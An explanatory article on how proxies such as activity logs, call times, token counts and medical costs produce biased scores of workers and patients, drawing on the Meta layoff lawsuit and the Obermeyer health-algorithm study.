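# Unfair and biased measurement of wellbeing and performance when automated systems rely on poor proxies

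## What it means to measure a person by proxy

Many organisations now use numbers to assess people. An employer may rank call-centre staff by the length of their calls, a school may use test results to predict which pupils are likely to fail, and an insurer may use a phone's step count to estimate how healthy a customer is. In each case the organisation wants to know something about a person that nobody can observe directly, so it measures something else instead. Social scientists call what the organisation wants to know a *construct*, such as job performance, health or wellbeing. A *proxy* is the recorded quantity used in its place, and a *score* is the number or rank that an automated system calculates from proxies.

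*Operationalization* is the decision to treat a recorded quantity, for a particular purpose, as the unobservable construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms researchers have found in computer systems come from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy. They add that computer scientists tend to overlook this step and treat the two as the same thing. The two are easy to confuse. Once a firm has labelled its count of closed support tickets "productivity", its managers have little reason to ask whether the count measures productivity.

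### Height and socioeconomic status

Jacobs and Wallach begin with height because it is one of the easiest things to measure about a person. Even so, someone has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and sitting height may be more useful for a person who uses a wheelchair. The person measuring may also hold the ruler at an angle or misread a mark. These errors go in both directions, so the average of many readings approaches the true height if the ruler is accurate.

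The average error in heights from dating profiles differs between men and women. For *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) measured 40 men and 40 women who used online dating in New York, in a laboratory and without shoes. The men's profiles overstated their height by 0.57 inches on average and the women's by 0.03 inches. (The paper also gives a second pair of averages, 0.51 and 0.17 inches, in which the men's figure is again larger.) Collecting more profiles would not remove this error, since a thousand profiles with the same pattern would still make men appear about half an inch too tall on average.

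Jacobs and Wallach, describing this study, write that men are also *more likely* to overstate their height, but the data don't support this. Some 55% of the men and 42% of the women misstated their height by more than half an inch, and Toma and colleagues found no reliable difference between those shares. They did find a modest difference in the average size of the error. Men's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.8 inches, which is larger than the difference between the men's and women's averages, so the group average is a poor guide to any one man's error.

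Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure because it can't be observed directly. The simplest proxy is income. Jacobs and Wallach point out that using it assumes both that status and income are the same thing and that the recorded income is the real income. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, an artist with a large fortune and small earnings has a higher status than her income indicates, even if her tax return is accurate.

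A system can measure the right thing but record it wrongly, as happened with income in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that depends on monthly earnings. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account within a one-month window, whose start depended on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments fall in one window and appear to earn £2,000 a month.

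### A simple model of the error

A one-line equation covers most of these cases:

X = T + b + e

X is the score, and T is the true level of the construct on the same scale. The term b is an error that the members of a group share, and e is random error, which varies between people and occasions and averages zero. The usual textbook model has only a true value and random error. Trochim, in *Measurement Error*, splits the error in two because some errors affect most or all of a group. For example, children's moods on the day of a test contribute to e, raising some marks and lowering others. Loud traffic outside the classroom contributes to b because it lowers everyone's marks.

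If the traffic lowers every pupil's score at a school by five points, the ranking within that school stays the same. The five points matter when someone compares those pupils with pupils at a quiet school. For fairness, the important question is whether b differs between groups, and Lumen Learning's *What Diminishes Reliability, Validity, And Power?* notes that some writers use "bias" to mean such a difference. In the dating profiles, b was about half an inch for men and close to zero for women, and e was the scatter around those averages.

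If a system scores the same person n times, the average score is T + b plus the average of n random errors. As n grows, the random part shrinks towards zero but b stays the same, so more data of the same kind makes the score steadier without correcting b. A measure can therefore have high *reliability*, giving the same result whenever the thing measured has not changed, and still be wrong for a whole group by the same amount every time.

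The other consequence concerns comparisons. For two groups, A and B, the gap between average scores is

mean X(A) − mean X(B) = [mean T(A) − mean T(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

The scores supply only the left-hand side of the equation. A gap of six points could be a real difference in the construct, a difference in error, or some of each. Equal averages don't rule out either difference, because the two can cancel out. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), a report on school testing in the United States, therefore rejects the idea that unequal results show a test to be unfair. The test may be recording real differences, which may themselves come from unequal chances to learn. More elaborate comparisons have a similar weakness. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), an algorithm can satisfy the usual statistical criteria of fairness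 between groups and still predict the wrong quantity. Separating real differences from error requires outside information, ideally a *reference measure*, which is a slower and better-validated assessment of the same construct. Toma and colleagues could use a tape measure, but nothing that good is available for job performance or wellbeing.

The model simplifies by giving every member of a group the same b. But the daters whose height was furthest from average misstated it more, so the error depended on T as well as on sex.

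### Three routes to unfairness

*Differential measurement error* is error whose average size or spread differs between groups. It can arise in three ways, which require different remedies.

**The proxy leaves out part of the construct.** Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this construct underrepresentation, meaning that the assessment is too narrow. Suppose a job consists of serving customers (T₁) and training new staff (T₂), so that T = T₁ + T₂. A proxy that counts only customers gives everyone a score that is too low by T₂. If one group of workers does ten points' worth of training on average and another does two, b is −10 for the first group and −2 for the second, even if the proxy counts customers accurately. If both groups do the same amount of training, the omission favours neither group but is still unfair to the individuals who do most of it. Fixing the problem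 requires a way to measure the missing part.

**The proxy under-records some people.** A proxy can cover the right activity or condition but record less of it for some people than for others. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading, so poor readers and pupils with limited English get lower marks than their knowledge deserves. Medical spending has the same defect as a proxy for illness, since patients with poor access to care run up smaller bills than equally sick patients with good access. The error can also raise scores, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know. The recording itself needs to be fixed, because adding a second proxy from the same defective record may do little good.

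Whether it is unfair for a test to demand a particular skill depends on what the test is meant to measure. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of broader mathematical ability should cover. Similarly, an employer can judge whether it is fair to mark down a worker's written English only by specifying what the job requires.

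**The proxy is noisier for some people.** The average error may be the same for everyone, even zero, while the spread of e differs. Universal Credit is a fairly good example. If a claimant's payday varies, one monthly window may include two pay packets and the next none, and over a year the errors may roughly cancel. But the benefit depends on each month's figure separately, and rent is due every month. Jacobs and Wallach write that many people, especially those with irregular pay, received substantially less than they were entitled to.

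Suppose an employer dismisses anyone who scores below 50, and two workers from different groups both have a true level of 60. If random error is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the first group and 15 in the second, the first worker has about a 2% chance of scoring below 50 and the second about 25%. A worker whose true level is 40 has about a 2% chance of passing in the first group and 25% in the second. The noisier measure therefore harms a group's able members and protects its weak ones, which a comparison of group averages would not reveal. For this reason, the National Research Council includes similar reliability across groups among the conditions for interpreting scores the same way.

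*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work by Gruber and colleagues showing that training a statistical model on faulty records can produce systematic bias even if the errors in those records are random.

### When people disagree about the construct

All of this assumes that there is one true level, T, that a better instrument would measure. That assumption is safe enough for height, but less safe for performance and wellbeing, because reasonable people disagree about what those words cover.

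A sales director may think of performance as results. Many psychologists who study work prefer to define it as behaviour that serves the organisation's goals and that the worker controls, so that poor results caused by a bad economy don't count as poor work. Santalla-Banderali and Alvarado (2022), in *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, describe the main components found in the literature: doing the core tasks, supporting the social setting of work (by helping colleagues, for instance), adapting to change, and refraining from harmful conduct. They also report wide disagreement about the list and note that organisations often assess only the core tasks. Preventing problems is especially hard to credit, because success leaves nothing to count. The title of Repenning and Sterman's (2001) article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems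 that Never Happened*, expresses this complaint about process improvement.

Still, there is some support for using a single number. Santalla-Banderali and Alvarado cite an analysis by Viswesvaran and colleagues in which one general factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance ratings by supervisors and peers. People who do well on one component tend to do well on others. But those ratings came from people who knew the work, so the result does not show that a count of emails would track the same factor. Other things also account for the remaining variation, roughly 40%.

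Wellbeing can mean feeling well, functioning well, or judging one's own life to be good, and a person can have one without the others. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted and short-tempered for months and still say that life has never been better. Someone with depression may get to work on time every day. Which of them has higher wellbeing depends on the definition chosen, however precise the sensor. Feelings also change from day to day, so a measure of mood that gives different readings on Monday and Thursday may be working properly.

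Jacobs and Wallach describe two ways that researchers handle constructs such as wellbeing. Some accept a measure as valid only if everyone agrees on what the construct means, while others ask only that the measurer state which meaning they are using. Jacobs and Wallach favour the second approach as more practical. It also seems to be the only workable one for an employer, who can't settle what wellbeing is before running a staff survey. The employer must then report the result as "how often people report feeling stressed" rather than as "wellbeing".

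### Two meanings of "proxy"

In writing about discrimination, "proxy" also commonly means a variable that stands in for race, sex or some other protected characteristic. A postcode can be a proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, so a lender that never asks about race may still treat races differently by relying on postcodes. Auditors sometimes use such proxies on purpose, estimating race from surname and address because they have no record of it, but this introduces measurement error. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that misclassifying people blends the effects for different groups together and, under certain conditions, shrinks the differences between them, so an audit can make a disparity look smaller than it is.

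Proxies for race or sex and proxies for the outcome being measured create separate problems. An employer could remove every variable that correlates with sex and still score women unfairly if its measure of performance omits work that women do more of. Below, "proxy" means a stand-in for the outcome unless race or sex is mentioned.

### Why convenience drives the choice

People who build scores usually start with the data, whereas the textbook order is to define the construct, design an instrument and then gather data. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, note that predictive models predict whatever outcomes are readily available in existing records, such as supervisors' reviews in place of job performance. An *activity log*, the automatic record of what someone does on a device or system, is even more convenient, because the software already produces it as it runs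 and reusing it takes almost no extra work.

Some constructs are hard to measure except by proxy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure if not for practical barriers, such as detailed health needs. Much of what employers and health services want to know is probably closer to the second kind. They could interview people or observe their work, but this would take time and money.

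For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they made do with the data at hand, trying one prediction target after another until something was good enough. They weighed validity against simplicity, cost, predictive accuracy and ease of reuse elsewhere, and often compromised on validity. They were less flexible about accuracy. One participant would decide whether to continue a project by checking if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of how well it ranks cases, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Such a cut-off is harder to set for validity, which has no single figure and must be judged from several kinds of evidence.

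The interviewees had given this some thought. One, who worked on an online mathematics tutor, would have turned down extra testing even if schools had allowed it, because tests take time from a crowded school calendar. This interviewee accepted a rougher measure partly because the result had few consequences. That argument is respectable for a tutoring program but much weaker for a score used to decide who keeps a job. The researchers interviewed fifteen people, whom they found through their own professional networks, so the study cannot show how common any of this is. None of the fifteen took part as a specialist in workplace monitoring.

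Logs also appeal because they look objective, but somebody chose to count keystrokes and to treat more of them as better work. That is true even if the count is exact and no supervisor's temper or favouritism affects it. Jacobs and Wallach raise the same objection to the makers of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool's documentation describes its approach as an "objective method", but it counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its figures depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

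## Choosing the data: what email and activity logs record and what they miss

To turn an activity log into a score, an employer usually counts its entries, such as messages sent or keys pressed, or adds up the minutes spent on calls. The total depends on how much useful work a person does, but also on three other things:

N = W × q × s × k

N is the number of entries, W is the number of weeks the person was at work, and q is the useful work they did per week. The system records a share s of that work and produces k entries per unit of recorded work. The employer wants to know q but has only N. Ranking people by N reliably ranks them by q only if W, s and k are about the same for everyone.

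Suppose three benefits advisers each do 40 hours of useful work in a week. The first works mostly by email and chat, so the system records 90% of the work, at ten entries per recorded hour, for a total of 360. The second sees clients in person, so the system records only half of the work, and at the same rate the total is 200. The third works online like the first but writes one long message where the first writes three short ones, so the total is 120. Judged by these counts, the third adviser looks a third as productive as the first. The counts also leave out quality, since a message that settles a complaint counts the same as one that starts a quarrel.

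### Emails and messages

Mail and chat systems store the sender, recipient and time of every message, and some tools also analyse the text. Counting messages is most defensible where the job is answering them and everyone gets a similar mix, as on a support desk with a shared inbox. Elsewhere, the count misses the work of people who read for days before writing anything or who settle things by walking over to a colleague's desk. It is especially inaccurate for mentoring. If a junior employee messages a senior one for help and the senior one spends half an hour explaining the answer aloud, the log shows one message from the junior employee and none from the senior. Counts can also overstate someone's work. A deaf employee who writes where colleagues would phone will probably send more messages than those colleagues for the same work.

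Microsoft met these objections in 2020, after it launched Productivity Score, a feature of its Microsoft 365 office software. Millman reported in *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash* that employers could see data on individual employees by default. Wolfie Christl, a researcher at Cracked Labs, an independent institute in Vienna, pointed out that a manager could look up how many days an employee had sent email, used chat or "mentioned" colleagues. He objected to both the surveillance and the measurement. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Criticised For 'Workplace Surveillance' Feature* quotes him on "highly arbitrary metrics", and according to 9to5Mac, he worried that employers would judge people on such counts and ignore the quality of their work.

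Microsoft had described the feature as "not a work monitoring tool". It said that the feature showed each user's data only as a 28-day total, that customers could anonymise the data, and that individual data helped IT staff give technical support. Christl answered that another Microsoft product, Workplace Analytics, gave every employee an "influence score" for how well connected they were in the company. That was a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any employer used Productivity Score to judge its staff.

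About a week after Christl's posts, Microsoft removed user names from the product. It also said that the score measured an organisation's adoption of technology and "was never designed to score individual users". The score is much easier to defend as a measure of adoption, because the number of days on which people used chat is decent evidence of whether a company has adopted chat, but not of whether anyone there works well. Microsoft did link adoption to performance, citing research that people who share files in the cloud instead of emailing attachments can save up to 100 minutes a week. But even if that is right, the benefit depends on what people do with the time.

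The name still overstated what the score measured. The score ran from 0 to 800, with up to 100 points for each of eight categories, and three of these were network connectivity, the health of the Microsoft 365 apps, and a measure of the devices. A company could therefore raise its productivity score by fixing its network. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Adoption Score Product Replaces Productivity Score* (2022) reports that Microsoft eventually renamed the product Adoption Score. In early 2026 Microsoft also dropped the three technical categories, so the score now measures how far staff have adopted Microsoft 365 and Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

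Removing people's names protected them from this product, but it did not make message counts a better measure of performance. An employer with the underlying mail records can still count the messages.

### Keystrokes and mouse movement

Monitoring software can record key presses, mouse movements, and often pictures of the screen. In jobs where typing is the product, such as data entry, keystrokes may track output reasonably well if the employer allows for mistakes. Many employers use the data to infer whether someone is working, and the software marks a worker as idle when the keyboard and mouse have been still for some minutes. That inference is valid only if useful work always involves using the keyboard or mouse.

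*The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a 2022 New York Times investigation by Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram, describes cases where activity logs missed work. A supervisor of social workers and therapists at UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, told the reporters that laptops marked her staff idle while they talked with patients about addiction or visited treatment centres. At another company, a finance executive was paid only for the time when software detected her working. It did not register sums done on paper, reading printouts or thinking, and she had to ask for approval to have that time counted. She also managed about a dozen people, and mentoring them often left no digital trace.

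These accounts come from individual workers, so they can't show how often such software makes mistakes, but they do show that the errors follow a pattern. In the equation, s is close to 1 for someone who processes forms all day and may be below a half for a therapist. If a company applies the same idle threshold to everyone, the scores will therefore reflect differences between occupations more than differences between people, and people whose work consists of listening will score lowest.

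Assistive technology can also distort activity counts among people in the same occupation. Someone with a hand injury may dictate a report, and depending on how the software passes the text along, a keystroke counter may record few key presses or none. Word prediction, which completes a word after two or three letters, also lowers the count. A blind person who uses a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen, usually navigates with the keyboard and hardly touches the mouse, so a score based on mouse movement would be too low and one based on key presses might be too high. No single correction factor suits all of these people. An employer could count finished documents instead of keystrokes, so that the measure no longer depends on how people enter text. The count would still reflect any real difference in how long a task takes with the equipment available.

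### Calls and appointments

A phone system or booking system records when a conversation starts and ends. An employer who treats a short average duration as good performance assumes that the conversations are equally difficult and that each one ends because the work is done, when the customer may instead have given up.

The Associated Press interviewed Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, for *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (ABC News, 2026). She saw clinic patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, reviewed their histories and blood tests, and adjusted their medicines. Many spoke limited English, so she often worked through interpreters. Duong said her employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. She eventually went on medical leave and began helping to organise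 a union, and she says her employer dismissed her after the leave. This is only her account, and it doesn't establish why she lost the job.

Suppose a consultation takes 20 minutes without an interpreter and 35 with one. A pharmacist who needs an interpreter for one patient in ten averages 21.5 minutes, while a colleague who needs one for half her patients averages 27.5, even though the two spend the same time on comparable patients. Comparing interpreted appointments only with other interpreted appointments would remove the six-minute gap. It would not help a pharmacist whose patients are sicker than average unless the clinic also recorded how sick they were. It also wouldn't show whether a longer appointment wasted time or was the reason a patient took the right dose.

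Some employers give activities different weights instead of counting every event equally. Kantor and Sundaram described hospice chaplains in Minnesota whose employer required them to earn productivity points. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, taking part in a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a phone call to grieving relatives earned a quarter of a point. Weighting is better than equal counting, but someone has to choose the weights, and in this case seven calls to grieving relatives counted as much as one funeral.

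The points also depended on events outside the chaplains' control. Chaplains had to plan how many points they would earn each day, but patients cancelled, broke down or died. One chaplain said she had to choose between the patients who would earn her points and those who most needed to see her. Another admitted to looking in on sleeping patients because it counted as a visit. For a hospice, the construct is presumably comfort to the dying and their families, which the number and length of visits measure poorly.

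### Code commits and AI tool use

Programmers save their work to a shared project in batches called commits, and the project's history records who made each one and when. Commits are arguably a better measure of output than keystrokes, because each one is a change that somebody thought worth keeping. But a manager who compares two programmers by counting their commits has to assume that they divide their work into pieces of similar size and difficulty. One programmer may commit every twenty minutes and another once a day. Some teams also merge several commits into one before adding it to the main project, so the same work can appear as fifteen commits in one team's history and one in another's.

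A commit history usually records little of the work of people who review others' code, talk a team out of a bad design, or spend a week finding a fault that takes one line to repair. When two programmers share a keyboard, their commits may appear under only one name. These omissions probably hurt senior staff most, since they tend to review and advise more, but that depends on the team.

Employers have recently begun to measure the use of AI tools too, usually in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads or writes. A dashboard may show how many tokens each employee uses. Token counts are less directly related to performance than commit counts, because they measure an input to the work rather than its output. A programmer who describes a problem precisely may get a good answer with a few thousand tokens, while a colleague who describes it vaguely may use a hundred thousand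 on repeated attempts. High use indicates good work only if the tool helps with the person's tasks and people use it about equally well. The count also misses the work of staff whose tasks don't suit the tools or whose assistive software doesn't work with them, and people can inflate it on purpose.

A company that has paid for an AI tool can legitimately use token counts to see whether anyone uses the tool and who might need training. Microsoft claimed the same purpose for its own score.

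### Work that does not count towards promotion

Offices also depend on tasks that benefit everyone but do little for the career of the person doing them, such as taking minutes, organising a leaving party or sitting on a minor committee. Most of these tasks leave no entry in any log that an employer would score. Whether the omission is unfair to a group depends on who does the work. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Linda Babcock, Maria Recalde, Lise Vesterlund and Laurie Weingart, 2017) reports a series of laboratory experiments on this question.

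In one experiment, people in anonymous groups of three had two minutes in which any member could press a button. If nobody pressed it, each member received $1. If somebody did, that person received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each. Everyone therefore wanted the button pressed but preferred someone else to press it. Over ten rounds, with new groups each time, women in mixed-gender groups pressed it about 3.4 times on average, and men in those groups about 2.3 times.

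When the researchers ran sessions with only men or only women, the two kinds of group were about equally likely to find a volunteer. Men pressed the button when no women were there to do it, which suggests that the difference came from what people expected of one another rather than from women being more willing to help. In another version, a fourth participant first asked one of the three to volunteer. Women received 44% more requests than men, from both men and women, and agreed to 76% of them, while men agreed to 51% of theirs.

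If a team with equal numbers of men and women divided its unrecorded tasks in the same ratio as in the first experiment, women would do about 60% of them. Any hours this took from their recorded work would lower their scores, even if everything in the log were accurate. It is uncertain how well the ratio applies to real offices, because pressing a button and receiving 75 cents less than the rest of the group is very different from chairing a committee, and office colleagues know one another and can return favours.

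An employer could try to log these tasks and give credit for them, but it would be hard to decide how much each should count, as it was with the chaplains' points. Taking turns is simpler. If everyone takes the minutes in rotation, the score still omits the work, but by about the same amount for each person.

### An example: leave

Absence reduces W, the number of weeks at work. W is the easiest of the four terms to correct because employers already know the dates of absence. Suppose two people each produce 10 units of work a week, but over 26 weeks one works throughout and the other is on leave for 12. Their totals are 260 and 140, so a ranking by total output puts the second person far behind, although both work at the same rate.

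Dividing by weeks worked makes the scores equal again, at 10 units a week each. But people who return from a long absence often need time to catch up. If the returner produces 6 units a week for the first four weeks back and 10 a week for the other ten, the total is 124, or about 8.9 a week. An employer that laid off everyone below 9 would lose this person and might sincerely believe it had adjusted for the leave.

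| Calculation | Worked all 26 weeks | On leave for 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Total, no slow return | 260 | 140 |
| Per week worked, no slow return | 10 | 10 |
| Per week worked, slow first 4 weeks back | 10 | 8.9 |
| The same, leaving out those 4 weeks | 10 | 10 |

Excluding the first four weeks after the leave brings the rate back to 10. However, someone has to choose that cutoff, and a person who needs eight weeks to recover will still score too low. The weeks before the leave may also need attention, because people hand over projects to colleagues, who then finish the work under their own names.

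Each correction also leaves fewer weeks of data, which makes the score noisier. If each person's weekly output varies at random around 10 units, with a standard deviation of 3, the chance that the average falls below 9 is about 4% over 26 weeks. It is about 11% over 14 weeks, and about 15% over the ten weeks left after the second correction. The corrected score is right on average, but the person who took leave is more than three times as likely to fall below 9 by chance as someone with all 26 weeks of data. Adding weeks from before the leave would reduce the noise, provided the job has not changed much since.

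None of these adjustments helps someone who was present all the time but produced less because of a disability. That person's W is 26, so dividing by it changes nothing. The remedy has to be something else, such as better equipment or a review of whether the job requires the output that the score counts.

An employer sharing out a bonus for that half-year might reasonably take the totals into account, subject to the law, because the person who worked all 26 weeks did produce 120 units more. In a layoff, the employer is choosing whom to keep, so what matters is how much each person is likely to produce from now on, which the totals predict poorly.

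Corrections like these depend on knowing the context, which is a reason to collect more data. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded a cybersecurity company, makes this case in ITPro's *Meta used a 'constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems' to target workers*. He argues that simple HR systems punish innocent people because they will mark down a delivery driver for a slow week without connecting it to a heatwave, a death in the family or a faulty vehicle. Extra data can help, but only if the employer uses them to adjust the score. The lawsuit he was commenting on alleges that Meta knew which workers were on leave and made no adjustment.

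### The Meta lawsuit: what the plaintiffs allege

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and it began the cuts on 20 May. Twenty-six of the people selected for layoffs sued Meta anonymously on 13 July in a federal court in northern California. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first against a major American technology company over the use of AI in layoffs.

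The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, and they had already begun it. They asked the court to keep them in their jobs during the arbitration. The judge therefore had to decide whether to order a temporary halt, not whether Meta had discriminated.

All 26 Meta employees had taken, requested or received approval for legally protected leave in the previous two years. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, report that about half had done so for pregnancy or caregiving: eight women on maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men on parental leave, and a woman who had cared for a relative. Others had taken medical leave.

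According to the 71-page complaint, Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists them:

- Metamate, an assistant based on a large language model;
- "second brain" agents, AI programs trained on employees' own messages and documents;
- productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, browser history, messages and email;
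- dashboards of AI token use;
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews.

The plaintiffs also say that an engineer, rather than a senior manager, announced the monitoring programme in an internal post that few people would have noticed, and that on at least some teams the monitoring did not require employees' consent. They say that Meta used the data to build AI tools. A company could do that without using the data to choose whom to lay off.

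The plaintiffs' central claim, which concerns W, is that the systems kept scoring people during protected leave, when they could not produce the activity and AI-use figures that the scores depended on. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* (2026), a law firm's note, describes one plaintiff's allegation that her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated the absence as a gap in use instead of removing it from the period. If that is accurate, Meta had not made even the first correction in the example above. The plaintiffs also argue that the practice had a disparate impact on women, who take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. In American law, the term means an unequal burden from a rule that looks neutral. They add that Meta failed to run the bias tests that rules in California and New York City require.

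Some of the individual allegations are harder to connect with software. One man says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected. Another plaintiff, a manager, says that his review noted a demotion after he returned from medical leave, and that Meta put him on the list sixteen days into a second leave. A third was laid off on pregnancy leave two days before she gave birth. If these accounts are true, they may show that people at Meta held leave against employees, which would be serious, but they don't show that an activity score put employees at a disadvantage for taking it.

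The 26 cases also cannot establish that people who took leave were more likely to lose their jobs. If 5% of Meta's staff had taken protected leave in the period, a layoff of 8,000 people that ignored leave would have included about 400 who had taken it. Testing the claim requires the layoff rate for everyone who took leave and the rate for comparable colleagues who did not, and Meta has those figures.

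### The Meta lawsuit: Meta's reply and the court's rulings

Meta denies the claims. Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, said in a sworn court declaration that business leaders had made the selections using documented, neutral criteria. Sellers lists these as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan stated that AI made none of the selections and that leave and disability played no part. Meta has also denied considering AI usage when picking people for layoffs or reviewing their performance, according to Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*.

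If this account is right, the plaintiffs' main theory fails, but the performance ratings on the list could still be a problem. A rating for a half-year that included twelve weeks of leave may reflect the absence, whether a manager or a program produced it. Holland & Hart make the related point that human review adds little if a manager simply approves a ranking based on faulty inputs. The public record does not show that either problem occurred at Meta.

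On 17 July, Judge William Orrick denied the first request, for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that would have stopped the layoffs from taking effect on 22 July. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not met the higher standard of showing that they would probably win. He wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened" (quoted in Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*), and they had no evidence to counter Meta's sworn account. He also wrote that the exchange of evidence in arbitration would be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

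The plaintiffs also had to show harm that no later award could repair. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* (2026) reports that Orrick held that money or similar relief could remedy four of the five harms they listed, including lost health insurance and lost shares. The fifth concerned immigration status. Four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected those four.

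The plaintiffs' lawyers said in a news release that the order confirmed the core of the case was "moving forward". That is a generous reading of a ruling that went against them, although Orrick said he might reconsider if they found evidence of whether and how Meta had used AI improperly. The lawyers publicly asked current and former employees to come forward with such evidence.

At a hearing on 24 August, the plaintiffs sought a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have preserved their jobs and benefits until the arbitrations ended. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that Orrick said they were unlikely to get one. He was not persuaded from the record that they would probably succeed, and he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration. His remarks were not a final decision on the claims,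 and no later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

No court has therefore ruled on whether Meta used activity logs or AI to choose whom to lay off. The answer may stay private because arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that an employee who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated would have no way to share the proof with colleagues. The plaintiffs can still ask the arbitrators for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

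## Choosing what a model is trained to predict

Some scores are just sums of log entries, but many come from a statistical model that learns from past cases. An employer might take the application form of everyone it has hired and the rating each person received a year later, and train a model to predict the rating from the form. The recorded outcome the model learns to predict is its *label*, and the data it predicts from are its inputs. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, which usually means predicting the average label among people with the same inputs.

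A model trained on managers' ratings predicts those ratings, including the managers' errors. Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels in records they set aside from training. Those labels are also managers' ratings, so a model can score very well even if the ratings are a poor measure of performance. If the gap between the label and the construct it is meant to measure is larger for one group than for another, the resulting unfairness is called *label-choice bias*.

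### A health algorithm trained on cost

The best-known case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

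The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

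Black and White patients had similar average scores, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles respectively, but Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Comparing average scores would have missed this difference, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

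The disparity arose because the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost.

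Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to relations between patients and doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients in the hospital's records also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergencies and dialysis, as one would expect if they were often treated late. The study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

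The researchers simulated the gap's effect on admission to the programme by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is not a forecast, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, and it never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient.

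A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models, changing only the label each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
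| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all of these outcomes reasonably well, so a developer looking only at accuracy might have chosen any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Even the last label is imperfect, because it counts only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, and people with poor access to care see fewer doctors.

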